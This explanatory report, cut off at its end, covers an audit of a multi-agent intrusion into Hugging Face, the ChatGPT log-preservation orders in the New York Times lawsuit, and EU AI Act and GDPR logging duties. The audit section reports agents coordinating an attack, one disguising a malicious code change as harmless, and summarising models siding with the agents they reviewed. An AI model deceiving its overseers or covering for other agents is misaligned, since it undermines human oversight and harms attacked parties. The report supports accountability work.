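The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it would have been hard to establish which of several agents had made a discovery first.

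Wijk and colleagues dated transcript entries using moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated response from a website. Software collected these clock readings and estimated the times between them by counting entries. If entry 100 contains a reading of 14:00 and entry 120 a reading of 14:10, entry 105 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30.

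This assumes that every entry took the same amount of time. If the agent spent eight of those ten minutes waiting for one command to finish, the estimate could be off by several minutes. The software estimated times before the first reading and after the last by extending the pattern of nearby readings, if at least four fitted well. Otherwise it relied on the approximate start or end time.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from the others. The median error across about 139,000 readings was about 12 seconds. Nine out of ten estimates were within about a minute, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off.

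These results are probably better than typical, because the test could use only places with a clock reading, and clock readings tend to occur close together. Errors could reach hours where readings were sparse, or near the beginning or end of a transcript. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check. The ten clock readings were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

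The reconstructed timing is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on the morning and afternoon of 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they were a minute apart. An ordinary OpenTelemetry trace records start and end times, which would have made most of this work unnecessary.

### Gaps left by restarts

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Sometimes a container restarted from an earlier state, which erased everything since then from the agent's memory and transcript, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board.

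Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. The same agent wrote both, and in its later reasoning it remarked on finding messages it did not remember sending. An auditor with only the transcript might have concluded that someone else had posted them under the agent's name.

Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that restarts had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board. This fits the sampling result, but outsiders can't check the calculation because OpenAI removed the details of how long restarts lasted.

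Other transcripts ended too early. Three sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the last entry in the posting agent's transcript. Many agents also stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, including every important coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face's count for that day fell by about half, and its staff could not have explained the drop from their own logs.

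### AI models as readers of the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. Hugging Face observed that AI agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

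Both teams therefore had AI models do most of the reading, and both ran into the safety filters on commercial models, which tend to block the kind of attack commands that filled the evidence. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Its analysis took hours instead of days, although the disclosure gives no error rate. OpenAI turned off the relevant filters for the investigators and let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

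Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote up their conclusions. The investigators also read many messages and selected passages themselves, but mostly ones the models had picked out, so they were unlikely to see anything the models had missed.

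The models made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The models also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second model to review the case, it replied that the first model might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

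This bias is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. Ren and colleagues' proposal for trading firms avoids part of this problem by requiring the auditor to use a different model from the agent. Hugging Face met that condition, but only because the commercial models had refused the work.

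Checking the models' work was slow. The models wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but that no team could have covered this much material in six days without AI.

### Access on OpenAI's terms

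OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded.

Important events fell outside these limits. According to OpenAI, its agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such notes, but the staff on duty advised there was no need to stop it. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers have to rely on the company's account of these events.

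Even within the agreed period, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that date, OpenAI replaced the service that held the messages with an empty copy, though it reports that it preserved the old storage.

The investigators also could not question the research model that made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and reported that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun decisions with that model or replay them under changed conditions. For example, they could not tell a fresh group of agents that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags, and see whether those agents still attacked Hugging Face.

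OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and did so mainly to protect commercial secrets. The private version quoted over 100 passages of written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed figures on the agents' budgets. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

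### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected to nearly all of these terms. Some said three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size, and asked why OpenAI had excluded the attacks on its own systems. Others argued that a report shouldn't be called independent if the company under investigation can edit it and can decline to invite the investigators again. They pointed to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission, and suggested that the law should require something similar for serious AI incidents. Another objection was that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the agents began to cooperate, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

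Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their report. They took no payment apart from the free computing, but they write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admit this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They credit OpenAI with answering their questions openly and providing more data on request, and they consider the arrangement a strong precedent.

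The reply is convincing on the seven questions, because the investigators published their methods, error rates and doubts in unusual detail, but it does not address the complaint about the questions they could not ask. The increase from 285 transcripts to 1,300 also supports both sides. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts, but it could have refused. In early August the investigators had offered to publish with the smaller set if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI at first accepted. If OpenAI had not changed its mind, their report would have been based on less than a third of the activity related to the attack.

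## The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit: when a court orders records kept

OpenAI decided which records the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could see, but in a lawsuit a judge can make that decision instead of the company. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build AI models, and other news publishers joined the suit. The publishers asked for ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations between users and the chatbot.

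The plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence of copying, not to explain why ChatGPT gave any particular answer. An answer that reproduces an article is evidence regardless of what caused it. An auditor of the €80 refund needs more than the text of an answer, including the tool results, settings and approval from that particular run. Both the plaintiffs and the auditor depend on records that contain private details and that a company deletes on its own schedule.

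### The order to stop deleting

When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025, the publishers complained to the court that evidence was disappearing. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise deleted conversations, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

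By May, Wang still had no clear answer. In her *Order* of 13 May 2025, she told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The data included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

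Wang refused to reconsider. At a hearing on 27 May, she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein, who can overrule her, upheld the order on 26 June.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that programs use to call a model. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not store.

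OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it still held a limited set of data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. The set probably starts in April because OpenAI waited 30 days before erasing deleted conversations, so an order in mid-May could still save those deleted in mid-April.

Some customers also objected to the order. Jason Bramble, president of Spark Innovations, asked to join the case to oppose it, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation*. Willison expected that paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden.

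### Why deleted conversations might be different

OpenAI argued that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations anyway, so the smaller number it deleted would add nothing. This is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others. Wang had already described how they might differ, with the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to read Times articles without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

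Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose users keep 90% of conversations, and one in 10,000 of these contains a copied article. They delete the other 10%, where the rate is ten in 10,000. The true rate is then:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 10,000

A sample of the kept conversations would give a rate of about one in 10,000, roughly half the true figure, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Wang left open whether deleted conversations contained more copying and ordered OpenAI to keep the data in the meantime.

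### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI compresses older conversations before putting them into long-term storage. Only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable, so searching for a phrase requires decompressing the conversations first. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step.

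The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. So it wasn't designed to include the deleted conversations the May order was meant to save.

### Whole conversations or search results

In October 2025, the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI offered to search the sample instead, and described the proposal in a December memorandum (OpenAI, 2025). Software would look for agreed search terms and for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the matches. For everything else, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would count how people use ChatGPT, without anyone on the publishers' side reading the conversations.

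The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were the kind they were looking for. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI argued that the rest had no specific connection to the case.

The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the court calls the publishers, said they had not conceded that the rest were irrelevant. They also wanted to show that people use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers, and cited OpenAI research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. A chatbot can summarise an article well enough to replace it without repeating any of its sentences, and a search for matching words would miss that. Classifiers might find such conversations, but the publishers would have to trust categories they couldn't check against the text.

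OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. People use ChatGPT to write to their partners, manage their money and ask about their immigration status, but these users had no say in the case. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had successfully refused to hand over its own staff's conversations with an AI tool. The complaint about inconsistency was fair, although the Times had relied partly on reporters' privilege, a protection for journalism that most ChatGPT users could not claim.

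### How the judges weighed relevance, burden and privacy

Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records in a similar case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily.

On 3 December, Wang refused to change the order and explained her reasons more fully. She reasoned that conversations reproducing articles bear on the publishers' claims and that the others bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying without consent. That defence relies partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. She also considered the burden minimal. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she thought sufficient for privacy: reducing the conversations from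 tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting how the parties could use the material through a protective order.

OpenAI appealed to Stein, citing an earlier case in which an appeals court had stopped the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations. It also argued that shrinking the sample doesn't help the people still in it, and that a protective order doesn't prevent the initial disclosure to the other side's lawyers.

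Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. He was reviewing Wang's rulings only for clear error, not deciding which method was best, and he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

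The refund customer also sent the shop her message voluntarily, and the shop also keeps its logs in the normal course of business. If the shop stores every message in case of an audit, opposing lawyers in a later lawsuit might obtain them too.

### How de-identification works

De-identifying a conversation means removing the details that directly identify someone. For the sample, it involved roughly these steps:

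1. OpenAI retrieved the chosen conversations from storage and unpacked them.
2. Software searched the text for names, contact details and identifying numbers.
3. The software removed or masked each one it found.
4. OpenAI gave the publishers access to the result.

Redaction software can expose someone by missing a name or destroy evidence by removing too much. OpenAI (2025) told the court in November that redacting the logs at this scale was technically complicated. The sample it delivered on 15 December contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over 1,200 per log by the judge's figure of 15.4 million logs. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly with fewer redactions.

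OpenAI delivered a second version on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. In a later court filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that this version still hid many of their own names and web domains, which were among the words they most needed to search for.

### The refund message without its names

Suppose the refund customer wrote, "I'm Anna Berg of 14 Mill Lane, Cork. I'd like to return the kettle I bought for €80. I was ill and couldn't send it back sooner." De-identification might change the first sentence to "I'm NAME of ADDRESS" and leave the rest as it is.

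If the shop treated the rest of the trace the same way, the auditor could answer some questions but not others.

| Detail | After de-identification | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Removed | The auditor can't check that the writer placed the order |
| Address | Removed | The auditor can't compare it with the delivery address |
| Order number and payment reference | Removed | The auditor can't match the run to the payment service's receipt |
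| Item and price | Kept | The auditor can compare the refund with the price |
| Remark about the illness | Kept | The auditor can test whether it affected the decision |

The message still includes the illness, its most sensitive detail. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical or financial details. A stricter process could remove the illness too, but the auditor would then lose the most likely explanation for the exception.

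The choice of replacement matters too. If the kettle was a present for the customer's mother and the software replaced both women's names with NAME, the auditor couldn't tell who had been ill. Using PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 consistently would distinguish the two women, but it would also link everything the log contains about each of them, making both easier to identify.

### How the remaining details can identify someone

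Several harmless facts can point to one person when someone combines them. Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers. One in 200 bought this kettle, one in 50 of those asked for a refund after the deadline, and one in ten of those mentioned an illness. The expected number of customers who fit all three descriptions is:

100,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1

Anyone with access to the shop's orders and refund requests could probably find her. A stranger with only the message would have a much harder time, so the risk depends on what else the reader knows or can look up.

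OpenAI's memorandum cites a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The case proves that identification is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. AOL also released its data to everyone, whereas the protective order restricts who may read the ChatGPT conversations. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* still criticises Wang for relying on anonymisation. Its concern is reasonable because a conversation may include far more about its writer than a list of searches does.

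### The dispute over missing logs in 2026

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The publishers say OpenAI de-identified 78 million of them while it was arguing over the smaller sample.

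In January, the publishers had asked the court to penalise OpenAI (Lidgett, 2026, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*), but Wang put off a decision. They filed a broader request on 9 July. It relies partly on testimony from an OpenAI employee (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers say this testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims that it could not search its logs for their articles.

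The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. By their account, over a million of the 20 million chosen conversations disappeared before delivery, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, although these two figures add up to about 9%. They argue that the replacements made the sample less representative, with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news online.

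OpenAI rejects the allegations. It replied that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The wider case was also unresolved in early November, when the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

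The rules behind the request would also matter to a shop. A US company must start preserving evidence once it should know that it may be needed in a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic records it should have kept, and the loss harms the other side, a court can take steps to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A court could therefore hold missing traces against a shop that kept deleting them after a customer threatened to sue.

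A surviving log can also be hard to interpret. The publishers quote a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A company can easily avoid this problem by writing down what each field means while the people who designed the log still work there.

### What retention terms decide in advance

Courts can stop a company from deleting records, but they cannot recover what it never stored. OpenAI's statement gives these retention terms, with exceptions where the law requires it to keep data longer:

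| Service | How long OpenAI keeps the text | Available 60 days after a run? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes, unless the user deleted it early on |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | Depends on their choice |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store text for longer | Usually not |
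| API with zero retention | Never logged | No |

The refund program calls its model through an API. If the customer complains after two months, the provider will probably have erased the inputs and outputs of M1, M2 and M3. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider would never have kept a copy. The shop would then depend on its own trace, which would not include what the model read if it was recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings.

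Providers are taking different approaches to data retention. In August 2026, Anthropic confirmed a plan to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expects the change to be unpopular but considers it essential for detecting attacks "that span multiple requests". The concern is justified, since the Hugging Face intrusion was spread across hundreds of runs. OpenAI previewed a safety system for eligible business and API customers that is designed to work without retaining their data.

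Thirty days may be long enough to detect an attack, but many customers complain later than that. The shop should therefore set its own retention period and keep the exact text sent to M3 for at least as long as customers have to dispute a refund.

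## European law: duties to log decisions and duties to delete data

Two European Union laws affect how long a company keeps its traces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits which personal data it may keep and for how long. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, will require some organisations to keep logs of what their AI systems do for at least six months.

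The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but not handling refunds, so the Act does not require the shop to log anything.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. A woman asks for €5,000 and explains that she missed two payments last year because she was ill. The agent reads her application, gets her credit score from an agency, looks up the bank's lending rules and proposes a refusal, which an employee confirms.

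### What a high-risk system must log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may be putting health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or when someone has substantially modified it. They must also help the provider, which develops the system, monitor it after release, and help the deployer, which uses it, monitor it in operation.

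Article 12 does not name any field that a loan agent must record. The bank has to work out whether the model version, the applicant's income and the employee's approval are relevant. The article's listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person affected. A log that counted refusals and software errors each day might help the bank notice a fault, but nobody could use it to reconstruct an individual refusal. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". This suggests that a loan agent needs to record more than daily totals, but the Act does not specify how much more.

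The Act is far more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Suppose the police search a railway station's cameras for missing people:

| Required record | In the station search |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 08:00 to 10:00 on a given date |
| Reference database | The list of missing people |
| Input data that led to a match | The three face images that matched |
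| People who verified the results | The officers who compared the images |

If the cameras captured 10,000 faces, the list does not require the police to log the 9,997 that did not match. This protects passers-by, but no one can then use the log to find a missing person whom the system failed to recognise. The list also omits the software version and how similar two faces had to be to count as a match. The general duty applies to these systems too and may require both, depending on how the Act is interpreted.

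### How long the logs must last

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the rule reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the same period for deployers. If applicants often challenge refusals after eight months, the bank would have good reason to keep the logs for longer than the minimum.

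Banks must maintain the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, under a separate rule quoted in Cyberday's *Article 26.6*. That law has its own retention periods, as do the US rules on brokers' order tickets. The AI Act does not specify what happens if one of those periods is shorter than six months.

The phrase "under their control" matters when a bank builds its agent on another company's model. The bank would probably count as both provider and deployer of the loan system, and it controls the records its own program makes. It does not control the model company's logs, which may disappear after 30 days. The bank and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The bank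 could use the agreement to secure the complete model inputs and outputs, or at least a warning before the model changes.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

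Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched its loan agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. The rule leaves open whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. It probably should for an agent, since a new model can lead to a different decision on the same application. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

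The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III. It applies when a decision that relies on one of them has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

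artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. Formally, then, the right already exists. But it depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems points the same way. Someone whom a bank refuses in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

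### What the GDPR requires of the same log

The GDPR already applies to the loan log. Besides data minimisation, it requires the bank to delete personal data once it no longer needs them for their stated purpose. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so regulators judge each case. Covington's *Belgian Supervisory Authority Sanctions Data Broker* (2024) describes a company that supplied data mainly for advertising by post. The Belgian authority found that the company had collected more data than its purposes required and that 15 years was too long to keep them.

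The applicant has a right to a copy of her personal data, and the bank can't refuse merely because finding the data is a lot of work. Lexgo's *Workload is not an excuse* (2026) reports a Belgian decision of 6 May 2026 about a technician who had asked his employer for five years of weekly timesheets, roughly 260 documents. The authority confirmed that an organisation may refuse only requests that are "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive". The case did not involve AI, but the same rule would apply to a bank that objected to the length of its agent's traces.

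Under the GDPR, a company may fully automate a decision with serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. The regulation's introduction gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

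The loan refusal may fall under these rules despite the employee's confirmation. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The credit agency in the example may therefore owe the applicant an explanation even though the bank made the final decision. By similar reasoning, an employee who confirms nearly everything the agent proposes may not count as a real human decision-maker, although the SCHUFA case did not concern agents.

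Finally, the applicant can ask the bank to erase her data, for example because it no longer needs them or because she has withdrawn her consent and the bank has no other legal basis for processing them. The right has exceptions, which Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) reproduce in full in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*. The two most relevant to logs cover data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The others protect free expression, public health, and archiving or research.

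### When a duty to keep logs settles the matter

Suppose the bank refuses the loan in January 2028, and in March the applicant asks it to erase everything. If the AI Act requires the bank to keep its log until July, the exception for legal obligations lets the bank refuse to erase that log, but it must tell her why. Sun and colleagues describe a Danish case in which gambling law required the betting company Bet365 to keep betting data for five years. The regulator still penalised or warned the company because its reply to a customer's erasure request did not give this reason.

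However, the wording of the two laws is circular. The AI Act's six-month retention period applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations, such as this retention period. The most sensible reading is that the AI Act sets the minimum period and the GDPR limits what goes into the log. Courts have had no occasion to test this reading, because the duty to keep the logs does not yet apply. Until it does, in December 2027, the bank can't cite it to refuse erasure and needs another ground, such as financial law or a likely legal claim.

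Organisations often misjudge the exceptions to the duty to erase data. Sun and colleagues examined 205 enforcement decisions on erasure from the GDPR's first five years. In 78 of them, an organisation had misjudged an exception in the GDPR, the effect of another law, or both. They found no case in which a regulator had penalised an organisation for erasing data it could have kept, and they suggest that organisations should lean towards erasure when in doubt. That advice was reasonable for most of the companies they studied, but from December 2027 following it will be riskier for a bank, which could break the AI Act by erasing a required log too soon.

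### Where the laws pull in different directions

The exception for legal obligations covers only data that the obligation makes necessary. A police force can point to the Act's list to justify keeping the three matching faces. The bank has no such list, so if it stores the whole application, including the remark about the illness, it has to argue that Article 12's general purposes require this. A data protection authority may disagree. Because those purposes are vague, the bank has more freedom in designing its log, but it is also harder for the bank to justify refusing a request to erase the contents.

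After the minimum period, the bank will probably rely on the exception for legal claims. Nearly any refusal could lead to a claim, so a broad reading would let the bank keep every trace until the last possible deadline for suing. A narrow reading would cover only the traces of people who had already complained, and the bank would lose the evidence for many cases that reach court later. Neither reading fits well with the requirement that keeping the data be necessary. The bank might reasonably keep a short record of every refusal and the full trace only where a dispute seems likely.

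The conflict is sharper for health data, because the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions based on them unless the person explicitly consents or the law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The bank would need a what-if replay to show that the illness did not influence the refusal, so it would have to keep the remark. If it deletes the remark at once, it protects her privacy but can no longer show that it obeyed the prohibition. The Digital Omnibus extends a narrow permission to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, including use by deployers. This permission might cover a study of how the agent treats people who mention an illness, but it is doubtful whether it covers keeping one applicant's remark in case she complains.

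### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had provided no further information.

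CK took the city to court. That court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. There was reason to doubt it, because the agency had given CK information showing that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled CK to know.

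### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her data the agency used and how. The agency must explain its method even if the method is complicated.

Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, so the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general requirement. It suggested instead that the agency might tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The agency would also have to explain why the assessment it had described to her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

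If the bank sent the applicant a complete trace, that would therefore fail as an explanation. The bank still needs the trace, or something like it, to find out what happened. If the model's written reasoning gives a low income as the reason but the agent had reacted to the missed payments, a letter repeating that reasoning would not describe the principles actually applied.

The Court's suggestion about changed data closely resembles a what-if replay. Suppose the applicant earns €2,400 a month, and the bank reruns the decision 20 times at each of three incomes, leaving everything else unchanged:

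| Monthly income | Refusals in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| €2,400 | 18 |
| €2,600 | 11 |
| €2,800 | 2 |

The bank could tell her that with €400 more a month, the agent would probably have proposed approval. The table also shows that at her real income, the agent proposed approval in two of 20 runs. A conventional scoring formula gives the same person the same score every time, so the Court had no reason to consider whether an organisation must disclose that chance played a part in a decision.

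The timing of the reruns affects privacy. If the bank waits for a complaint before rerunning the model, it has to store the whole application, and the model may no longer be available. If it does the reruns at the time of each refusal, it can keep the small table and delete much of the text sooner. This takes 60 model calls per refusal and covers only the questions the bank thought to ask, so nobody could later test the effect of the illness. Rerunning at the time of refusal may still be the better compromise for routine cases.

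### Trade secrets and other people's data

The agency could not refuse CK's request just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

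The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and leaves the Austrian court to decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK therefore did not automatically get the formula or the list of other people's scores. This protects those people, but CK may have to trust an official to check the agency's account for her.

For the loan agent, the bank's secrets are probably its standing instructions to the model and its lending rules. The bank should store these separately from the applicant's data, so that it can send her the data and submit the secrets to a court. If one long prompt holds everything, someone has to separate the two by hand.

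The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. If the agent alone refused the loan, the applicant would seek an explanation under the GDPR. If an employee made a real decision with the agent's help, Article 86 would apply. The bank would then have to explain what the agent contributed and what the employee decided, so its log must record the two separately.

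### The refused loan, field by field

The following table applies these rules, as they will stand from December 2027, to the loan agent. The six-month minimum comes from the AI Act, and the other periods are one reasonable interpretation. Financial law may require the bank to keep some fields for longer. "Claim deadline" means the last date on which the applicant could normally sue.

| Field | Why keep it | How long | Who may read it | What remains unclear |
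|---|---|---|---|---|
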